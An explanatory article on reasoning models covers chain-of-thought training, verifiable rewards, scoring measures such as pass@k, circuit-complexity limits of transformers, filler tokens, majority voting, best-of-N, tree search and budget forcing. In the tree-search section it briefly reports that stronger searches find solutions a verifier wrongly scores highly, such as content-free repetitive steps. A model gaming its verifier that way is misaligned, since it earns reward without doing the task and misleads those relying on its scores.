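# Reasoning models: language models that think longer before answering and learn from checkable rewards

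## What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Developers train it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever produced the attempts that scored well. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, made the idea widely known, and by late 2026 the leading models generally worked this way.

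A reasoning model, as Raschka (2026) describes it in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, outputs intermediate text that works through the question step by step. Whether this resembles human reasoning is a separate matter, so the name is best not taken too literally. Raschka compares it to "neural network", a term that nobody now reads as a claim about how brains work. Popular accounts often assume that the process does resemble human reasoning, and borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's labels for fast and slow thinking, System 1 and System 2.

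### Tokens, sampling and pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. To extend a text, the network runs the tokens so far through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. This produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

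Sampling means picking each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, and a setting called temperature makes the picks more or less varied. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token. With sampling, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

The network's behaviour comes from its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust them using an enormous body of text, so that the network gives high probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions.

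*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented reasoning model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. The base model has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The web pages included a good deal of mathematics and code, and some contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began, which matters for any claim that the later training created the skill from nothing.

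### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of inputs and desired outputs and train the model to reproduce the outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written solutions often leave out the moments where the solver stops to check or reconsider, and gives this as a reason to be wary of using the method for reasoning.

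Reinforcement learning needs no model solution, only a way to score what the model produces. It has its own vocabulary. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over the responses it might write. For a question $q$ and a response $o$ made of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$, the policy $\pi$ gives the whole response the probability

$$\pi(o \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}),$$

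which is just the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one depending on everything before it. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. The reward is the number that the rollout earns. Training changes the parameters so that the average reward goes up, which in practice means making high-scoring rollouts more probable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method for language models, gets its reward from a second model trained on people's preferences. Reasoning models rely heavily on rewards from programs that check the answer. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* compares two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and scoring the reply takes judgement about clarity and completeness. The other asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program can extract the final number from the response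 and compare it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run the model's function against a set of tests.

This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and whatever judges the answers is the verifier. Lambert summarizes the training as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct answers, and repeating with the same questions.

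### A chain of thought on a small problem

Suppose the question is to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. An invented but typical chain of thought would go like this:

> The numbers add up to 10, so try 4 and 6. The product is 24, which is more than 21, so the numbers should be further apart. Try 3 and 7. The sum is 10 and the product is 21, so both conditions hold.
>
> Answer: 3 and 7.

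When the model produces "too big", its wrong guess and the product are still in its input, so the next guess can depend on them. A model that had to start with the answer would have no earlier guess to use. Under RLVR, the verifier would check only the last line, so a response ending in "4 and 6" would get a reward of 0 and one ending in "3 and 7" would get 1, whatever came before.

Real chains are much longer. In its developer guide, OpenAI gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Its customers pay for those tokens as output but cannot read them. Each token requires at least one more forward pass, so a longer chain uses more inference-time compute, the computation used to answer a question after training.

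Reasoning models also think before answering on tasks with no right answer. Lambert asked an ordinary DeepSeek model and the company's reasoning model, R1, for a short poem about a goldfish. The ordinary model began with the poem's title. R1 wrote several paragraphs of notes on bowls, sunbeams, verbs for swimming and how many stanzas to write before it wrote the poem.

### Prompting, tools and repeated calls

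People were prompting ordinary models to write chains of thought years before o1. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, with their steps written out, before each question and left the model's parameters unchanged. This more than doubled the share of problems that the largest GPT and PaLM models solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The instruction "Let's think step by step" can also produce a chain of thought without worked examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

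Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called o1 a specialized extension of the chain-of-thought prompting pattern, which is a fair description of its visible behaviour. But a reasoning model's parameters are different, because training has shaped what it writes in its chain according to whether its answers were right. It also writes the chain without being told to. Prompts that helped older models can even hurt. DeepSeek found that putting worked examples before a question consistently made R1's results worse. An ordinary model asked to think step by step is therefore not a reasoning model in the sense used here, even when its output looks similar.

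The definition is a little loose. Developers also make reasoning models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, but a small model that learned to imitate its chains of thought may not have been. People in the field still call the small model a reasoning model.

An agent is a system in which a model calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results and chooses what to do next. When DeepSeek released R1, the model could not use a search engine or a calculator, so it was a reasoning model but not an agent. Developers can also build an agent around a model with no reasoning training. Current products combine the two, and OpenAI's models can produce reasoning between tool calls. This complicates comparisons, because when a model can use a calculator, part of its score is due to the calculator.

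A reasoning model also differs from a program that calls a model many times and combines the results. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and very simple program of this kind. It sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and returned the most common final answer. This raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training. But the chains were independent, so if one ruled out a bad approach, the other 39 could not benefit, whereas a model writing a single long chain can use everything it wrote earlier.

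Commercial products do not always separate a single chain of thought from a larger system. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode that does more model work per question and combines it into one answer. Customers set this mode separately from how much the model should think. According to Raschka, the "Ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 splits the work among four subagents. A score from either one measures a system and may be a poor measure of a single chain of thought.

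### From prompting to selectable effort

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022. In 2022 and 2023 a few groups were already training models on whether their answers were correct, though Lambert notes that these methods did not reach the scale of later ones. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. The company reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question, but it hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's parameters for download and described its training, which rewarded correct final answers and did not grade the reasoning steps. Other developers followed quickly, and Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone.

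By the second half of 2026, the main choice for a user was how much reasoning to use, rather than whether to use a reasoning model at all. Developers now give their models an effort setting, which controls roughly how much the model thinks. GPT-5.6, from July 2026, came in three sizes with five or six settings each. OpenAI now offers levels from "none" to "max", but not every model supports all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, rejects requests for "none".

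### How researchers score the answers

A model's answers vary from sample to sample, so "accuracy" alone is ambiguous. The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw $n$ samples for a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. Then

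$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all the problems. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized draws that contain no correct sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the case of 50 correct samples out of 200. Pass@1 is 0.25, and the formula puts pass@10 at about 0.95. (The textbook prints 0.94, which is what one gets from the cruder $1 - (1 - 0.25)^{10}$, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues show to be biased.)

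Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, so a high score doesn't mean the model can identify the correct one. For one version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, Chen and colleagues found at least one correct program among 100 samples for 77.5% of their problems. When they chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single sample.

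Wang and colleagues' procedure samples many answers and returns the most common one. The majority-vote measure checks whether that answer is correct. Choosing the answer doesn't require knowing which one is correct, only final answers that a program can compare. Suppose the correct answer is 204. If five samples end in 204, 117, 204, 88 and 204, the vote returns 204. If they end in 117, 204, 117, 204 and 117, the vote returns 117, and with more samples from the same model it would probably return the same wrong answer. At least one of the five samples is correct in both cases.

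Many experiments on reasoning models use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students that the Mathematical Association of America runs and uses to help choose entrants for the national olympiad. Entrants have three hours to answer 15 questions, and in recent years the median entrant has solved five or six. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the exam and a blind guess is almost never right. Even combined, a year's two papers have only 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by over three percentage points.

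Scores on old AIME exams may partly reflect recall. *MathArena* (2025) found signs that the training data of most leading models included the 2024 problems. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet at low effort got two of the 2025 problems right using about 10 tokens each, too few to hold any hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam. This suggests that it recalled the 2025 answers and worked through the 2026 problems, though it doesn't prove that the 2026 exam was absent from its training data.

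The exam has also become too easy for the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on it, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The testing company Vals AI, whose *AIME* page showed a top score of 98.13% in April 2026, has stopped running it on new releases. The exam remains useful for testing smaller models and for measuring what a new training method adds.

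## Why writing out steps lets a network compute more

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, each token's position collects a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The designers fix the number of layers, so the network uses as many for an easy question as for a hard one.

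Hardware can process all the positions in a prompt at once, but the layers have to run in order because each needs the output of the one before. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. The number of layers limits serial depth in a single forward pass. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but no layers. If a problem takes 500 steps, each depending on the one before, a network with 60 layers has to find a shortcut or guess.

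Writing tokens overcomes this limit. Each token produced by the last layer is fed into the first layer on the next pass, so the network can build on a result that took all its layers to compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest sequence of dependent layer computations grows from $L$ to roughly $L \times T$.

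A token carries little information, though, since choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. Later positions can also read the internal states of earlier ones, but each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so the written token is the only route from the last layer back to the first. Another way to add serial steps is recurrent depth, which passes a token through the same layers several times before any output. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth.

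### Combining a list of permutations

A permutation of five items is a reordering of them, which can be written as a list of the numbers 1 to 5. To combine two permutations, we read the entries of the first list in the order given by the second. Combining (2,3,4,5,1) with (2,1,3,4,5) means taking the second entry of the first list, then its first, third, fourth and fifth, which gives (3,2,4,5,1).

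Suppose the question is to combine four of them: (2,3,4,5,1), (2,1,3,4,5), (1,2,3,5,4) and (3,1,2,4,5). With written intermediate results, the work looks like this:

> Start with (2,3,4,5,1).
>
> Apply (2,1,3,4,5) to get (3,2,4,5,1).
>
> Apply (1,2,3,5,4) to get (3,2,4,1,5).
>
> Apply (3,1,2,4,5) to get (4,3,2,1,5).

Each line depends only on the previous result and the next permutation in the list, so the work per line stays small however long the list is.

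A network that answers directly has to output the 4 at the start of the final list right after reading the question. It could save steps because the grouping of the permutations doesn't affect the result. It could combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then combine the two results. Combining 1,024 permutations this way takes 10 rounds instead of 1,023 steps. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of permutations while the number of layers stays fixed, so every network fails once there are enough of them.

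If one round took two layers, a 60-layer network would have enough layers for about a billion permutations, far more than any current model can read. So for this problem, the limit matters most in shallow networks, or where training hasn't found the shortcut. Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One is repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a product of two suitable large primes. Cryptographers conjecture that, even with many processors, nobody can do this much faster than by doing the squarings one at a time.

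### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists make the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that takes an input of a fixed length $n$. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The comparison works well because transformers, like circuits, do many operations in parallel over a fixed number of stages.

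TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length $n$ grows and whose size grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs. TC0 includes multiplying and dividing $n$-bit numbers. Without MAJORITY gates, the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

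*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines why a transformer that answers directly falls inside TC0. One can replace every part of each layer with a small circuit of constant depth, then connect the circuits. The total depth is constant because the number of layers is fixed. The MAJORITY gates compute the averages in the attention step.

The argument depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Researchers usually assume that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens that is about 20 bits, enough to hold a position or a count. With a constant number of bits, the transformer is limited to the weaker class AC0. Real systems are arguably closer to the constant case. Li and colleagues point out that BF16, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent the number 257. Their proof for the logarithmic case assumes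 rounding after every addition, as in real hardware, but covers only fixed-point numbers.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. The table shows the results for logarithmic precision, including a tighter limit that Li and colleagues later proved for the second row.

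| Tokens written before answering an input of length $n$ | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading, and some others |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time in the size of the input. It includes finding a route through a network and computing the output of a given circuit. Combining permutations of five items belongs in the third row, because the only thing to remember is which of the 120 possible orderings is the current one.

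A logarithmic number of steps adds no computing power because there are too few possible chains. If each token is a 0 or a 1, then $\log_2 n$ tokens can form only $n$ different strings. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the network would have written, so it doesn't need the extra depth.

Li and colleagues give a simple construction for longer chains. They number the $T$ gates of any circuit so that each comes after its inputs. The transformer then writes one token per gate in that order, so a circuit of any depth becomes a chain of $T$ tokens. At each step, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, which are either in the question or already written, and the feed-forward step computes the gate's output.

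Merrill and Sabharwal instead have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape to read and write symbols. Each token records one step of the machine. The transformer has no tape, so it rebuilds the part it needs from the tokens. It adds up the head's past movements to find its current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote.

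Both constructions use somewhat idealized transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's, each attention head spreads its weight equally over only the positions it selects, a position cannot attend to itself, and the network can normalize a chosen part of its internal state. Li and colleagues allow a different set of parameters for each input length. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta cites a 2026 proof that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, the kind real models use, can imitate any Turing machine if its chain of thought is unlimited.

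### The unproved assumptions

The conclusion that written steps add power depends on the assumption that P is larger than TC0. The permutation example needs a stronger assumption, that the class NC1 is larger than TC0. Circuits in NC1 have two-input gates and a depth that grows with $\log n$, as the pairing shortcut does. David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining permutations of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1. If that assumption holds, no transformer of fixed depth can combine these permutations for lists of every length.

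Neither separation had been proved as of August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta described whether TC0 equals P as an open question. AI systems have since settled several old problems in complexity theory, but the best-known results concern other questions. One is a proof about circuits that add and multiply numbers, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). P versus NP was still open in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that TC0 is smaller than P.

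Most specialists believe that TC0 is smaller, but such beliefs can be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers cared about the hypothesis largely because many other hardness results followed from it.

For transformers with a fixed number of layers and a constant number of bits of precision, a chain of thought enlarges the set of solvable problems, and the proof doesn't depend on any conjecture. Such a transformer is confined to AC0 when it answers directly, and AC0 circuits provably cannot decide whether the number of 1s in an input is odd. The transformer can solve this problem if it writes out a running tally.

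### An experiment with small transformers

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks, including the permutation problem. They trained some networks to give only the final answer and others to write the partial results first, as in the worked example. They also varied the number of layers. Each network trained for up to a million steps, with 64 newly generated examples in each.

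A network trained on partial results gets more computation at test time and more information during training. To separate the two effects, the researchers added a "hint" condition, in which the network had to predict the same partial results at positions within the question but never received them as input. This gave the network the extra information without the extra serial steps.

On permutations, only the networks that wrote out the partial results did well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what one would get by picking a number from 1 to 5 at random. The hints did not fix this, which is good evidence that feeding the results back in matters. Repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit showed the same pattern, with the largest gains in networks with few layers. For squaring, a single layer was enough once the network could write its steps. (The squaring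 task used primes below 1,000, so the cryptographers' conjecture doesn't strictly apply to it.)

The fourth task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a network can add them in parallel, and the problem is in TC0. As expected, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths. But writing the partial sums still helped, especially on long lists. TC0's limits can't explain that improvement, which probably comes from the step-by-step method being easier to learn.

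### What the tokens cost

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones that the network uses for a given token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, a chain of 10,000 tokens costs

$$2 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times 10^4 = 7.4 \times 10^{14}$$

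operations. A direct answer of 10 tokens would cost a thousandth of that.

By this rule, reading a 10,000-token prompt takes as much computation as writing 10,000 tokens. Reading is much faster, because the hardware can process the prompt's tokens together, whereas it has to finish each written token before it can start the next. A chain of thought is slow to write because it adds these sequential steps, which are also the reason it is useful.

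The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens in attention, which grows with length. Standard attention compares each new token with every token before it. After a prompt of $n$ tokens, writing $T$ more takes about $nT + T^2/2$ comparisons for every attention head in every layer. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token chain, that is about 60 million. Doubling the chain to 20,000 tokens doubles the computation estimated by the rule of thumb but raises the comparisons to about 220 million, nearly four times as many.

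These costs make much of the theory impractical to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a quadratic number of steps is enough to decide whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another. For a 1,000-token input, that means about a million tokens. They concede that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable.

### Dots instead of reasoning

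A chain of thought gives the network both more positions to compute at and useful text to use as input. Researchers separate the two effects by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. Filler adds width, because the network can work on the question at each extra position in parallel, but it doesn't add serial depth, because the filler tokens carry no results from the last layer back to the first. In terms of circuit complexity, a polynomial number of dots only lengthens the input, so the transformer stays inside TC0.

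Early results suggested that the extra positions helped little. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only dots before answering, as many as the reasoning would have taken, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues see this as support for their explanation.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler dots on artificial tasks that they failed without them, but only with training data designed for the purpose. When the training mixed filler with chains of thought whose steps depended on the particular problem, filler gave no improvement on inputs of length 12 and 14. One network exceeded 95% accuracy at length 10, but it still reached 93.0% with only a tenth of the dots, so most of the dots added little to its accuracy.

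Newer large models benefit without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions that require working out one or more intermediate values. On an addition task involving two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

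The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This makes sense because a position can attend only to what comes before it, so computation at dots placed ahead of the question can't use the question. The gains also show that the complexity results don't fully predict what helps in practice. A question can be well within TC0 and still be too hard for a particular network to answer in one pass, and extra parallel computation may then be enough. Sampling many separate answers also adds parallel computation without making any one chain deeper.

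### Whether training finds the solution

The constructions prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating these results to the behaviour of real trained models a central challenge for the field. The impossibility results concern inputs of unbounded length, so a network can fail in theory and still handle every input that anyone will give it.

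The proofs also assume that the model writes every token correctly. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A long chain is therefore useful only if the model is very reliable at each step or can recover from its mistakes.

Breaking a problem into steps can also make learning easier. A network that writes out partial results has to learn only how to get from one to the next, which may be far simpler than learning the whole function at once. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) argues that a chain of thought lets a transformer learn from fewer examples. The remainder task also suggests that writing out steps makes learning easier.

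But Li and colleagues chose the intermediate steps themselves and gave their networks millions of correct examples. When the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody supplies the steps, so the model has to occasionally produce a useful chain before training can reinforce one.

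## Ways of spending more computation on one question

A model can use more inference-time compute by writing a longer chain of thought. A developer can also run the model many times on the same question and choose among the results, or use a program to guide the model through a tree of partial solutions. These methods differ in how long the user waits, how much the answer costs, and whether they require a way to identify a correct answer.

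A model writes one longer chain serially, but it can generate the answers for a majority vote in parallel, since they are independent. The vote returns the most common answer. Best-of-N also generates N independent answers, but returns the one that a verifier scores highest. In tree search, the model writes several candidates for the first step of a solution, a verifier scores them, and the program extends only the promising ones before scoring again. These rounds have to happen in order, though the work within each one is parallel.

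Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and normally uses 10,000 tokens on a question, so an answer takes 200 seconds. The table shows what happens if the developer uses 16 times as many tokens and has enough hardware to run 16 copies of the model at once.

| Method | Delay | Cost beyond the 160,000 tokens | What picks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One longer chain | About 53 minutes | More attention computation | The model, as it writes |
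| Majority vote of 16 | About 200 seconds | Almost none | A count of matching answers |
| Best-of-16 | About 200 seconds, plus scoring | Scoring 16 complete answers | A verifier |
| Tree search with 16 branches | About 200 seconds, plus a pause for scoring at every step | Scoring every partial solution | A verifier |

One long chain needs much more attention computation than several short chains with the same total length. Ignoring the prompt, a chain of 160,000 tokens needs about 12.8 billion comparisons per attention head in each layer, while sixteen chains of 10,000 tokens need about 0.8 billion in total. The long chain also has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can handle.

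### When a majority vote helps

Take a question with two possible answers, on which each sample is right with probability $p$. A vote of five is right when at least three samples are, so its accuracy is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} p^i (1-p)^{5-i}.$$

For $p = 0.6$, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68%. For $p = 0.4$, the total is about 32%, so voting is less accurate than taking a single answer. More samples strengthen both effects. With 101 samples, the vote is right about 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second.

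When a question has many possible answers, a vote over many samples can be right even if most of the samples are wrong. If 40% of samples give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the vote will almost always be right. But if one tempting wrong answer appears in 45%, the vote will usually return that one. Once the vote has settled on the model's most common answer, drawing more samples doesn't help.

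The probability here is for a single question. A model with 60% accuracy on a whole test might be right every time on 60% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest, in which case voting would not change its score.

OpenAI's September 2024 results for o1 show both large and small gains from voting. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem and scored 83% with a vote among 64 samples. The same vote raised GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, from 9% to 13%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it raised o1 only from 77.3% to 78.0%. On most of the science questions that o1 got wrong, the wrong answer was probably also its most common one.

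### Best-of-N with a perfect verifier

A verifier can pick out a right answer even when few samples give it. If the verifier never makes a mistake, the method succeeds whenever at least one of the N samples is right, which has probability $1 - (1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the accuracy per sample. With 5% accuracy and 64 samples, this is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. A majority vote on the same samples might well fail. A 95% chance of at least one right answer requires roughly $3/p$ samples, which is 59 at 5% accuracy and 299 at 1%.

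In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks and measured coverage, their name for pass@k. They also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub where a project's own unit tests check each proposed fix. An open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of these problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

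The relative gains were sometimes very large. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 samples. But the older Pythia models solved none of those problems, even with 10,000 samples. Repeated sampling only helps if the model has some realistic chance of success.

For several models, each tenfold increase in the number of samples raised coverage by a roughly constant amount. Brown and colleagues fit most of their curves with the formula $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $c$ is coverage, $k$ is the number of samples, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Coverage rises this slowly even though the chance of failure on any one question shrinks exponentially as samples are added.

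Coverage can rise fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in samples if a test mixes questions of very different difficulty. Suppose a test has four equal groups of questions, on which the model's accuracy per sample is 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. With 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, coverage would be about 3%, 19%, 43%, 68% and 91%. Each tenfold increase solves most of the remaining questions in one group and a few in the next.

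### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Picking out the correct sample can be hard, as Chen and colleagues found with code. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had coverage of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the answer with a majority vote, with a reward model (a network trained to score responses), and with a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods, going from 100 to 10,000 samples, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

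Extra samples may not help if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of samples are right, then 84% of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.1% of samples are right, then only 9% of the accepted answers are, because there are far more wrong answers for each right one. Drawing more samples doesn't change these proportions. Questions that take a huge number of samples to solve therefore need the most accurate verifier.

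Some of the coverage could also come from lucky guesses, since these mathematics problems are graded only on the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reached 57% coverage on MATH with 10,000 samples, and it would be surprising if all of those correct answers came from sound reasoning. The researchers read 105 chains of thought from the 8-billion-parameter Llama that ended in correct answers on GSM8K, and judged 96 of them valid. This suggests that Llama's correct answers on school-level problems mostly come from sound reasoning, but the check didn't cover smaller models or harder problems.

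Even unit tests are imperfect verifiers. The researchers found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 93% on AIME when the company drew 1,000 samples per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. This was ten points higher than its score from voting over 64 samples. The gain suggests how much a good selection method could add, but some of it may come from the larger number of samples.

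The company's test on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, separates the two better. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it under the contestants' conditions, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 using the contest's public test cases, test cases the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, around the median for human contestants. It would have scored 156 if it had chosen the 50 at random.

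With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection method. The contest's grader served as the verifier instead. The model could write much better programs than those that earned its official score, but the system couldn't reliably identify them.

### Tree search

Best-of-N may waste computation by finishing solutions that went wrong in the first line. Tree search tries to drop them early. This requires a verifier that can evaluate unfinished solutions, usually a process reward model, which scores individual steps.

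Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested several kinds of search on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained the verifier to estimate, from a partial solution, how likely the model was to reach a correct answer by continuing. One of their methods was beam search. With 16 branches and a beam width of 4, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 candidates for the first step.
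2. The verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each of these, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and extending until the solutions are finished or it reaches 40 rounds.

The program then adds up the verifier's scores for all finished solutions that end in the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

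Lookahead search scores a step by letting the model continue for up to $k$ more steps and scoring the result. This takes about $k + 1$ times as much computation as beam search with the same number of branches.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-N at large budgets. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst for the same amount of computation. This is probably because a stronger search is also better at finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long.

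Beam search got worse with a larger budget mainly on easy questions. On moderately hard questions, it consistently beat best-of-N, because correct solutions are rare there and guidance along the way helps more. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

### Forcing a longer chain

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make one chain of thought longer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 processors and produced s1-32B.

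Budget forcing is a method for controlling how long a model thinks. To stop the model early, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, so the model has to answer. To make it continue, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After "Wait", it reread the word and counted three.

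Forcing longer thinking raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Blocking the marker twice and adding "Wait" gave 16 correct answers, while adding "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing gave 15. On MATH, "Wait" made no difference. These results suggest that forcing can help a little, but the differences are too small to show that one word works better than another. Gains stopped after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

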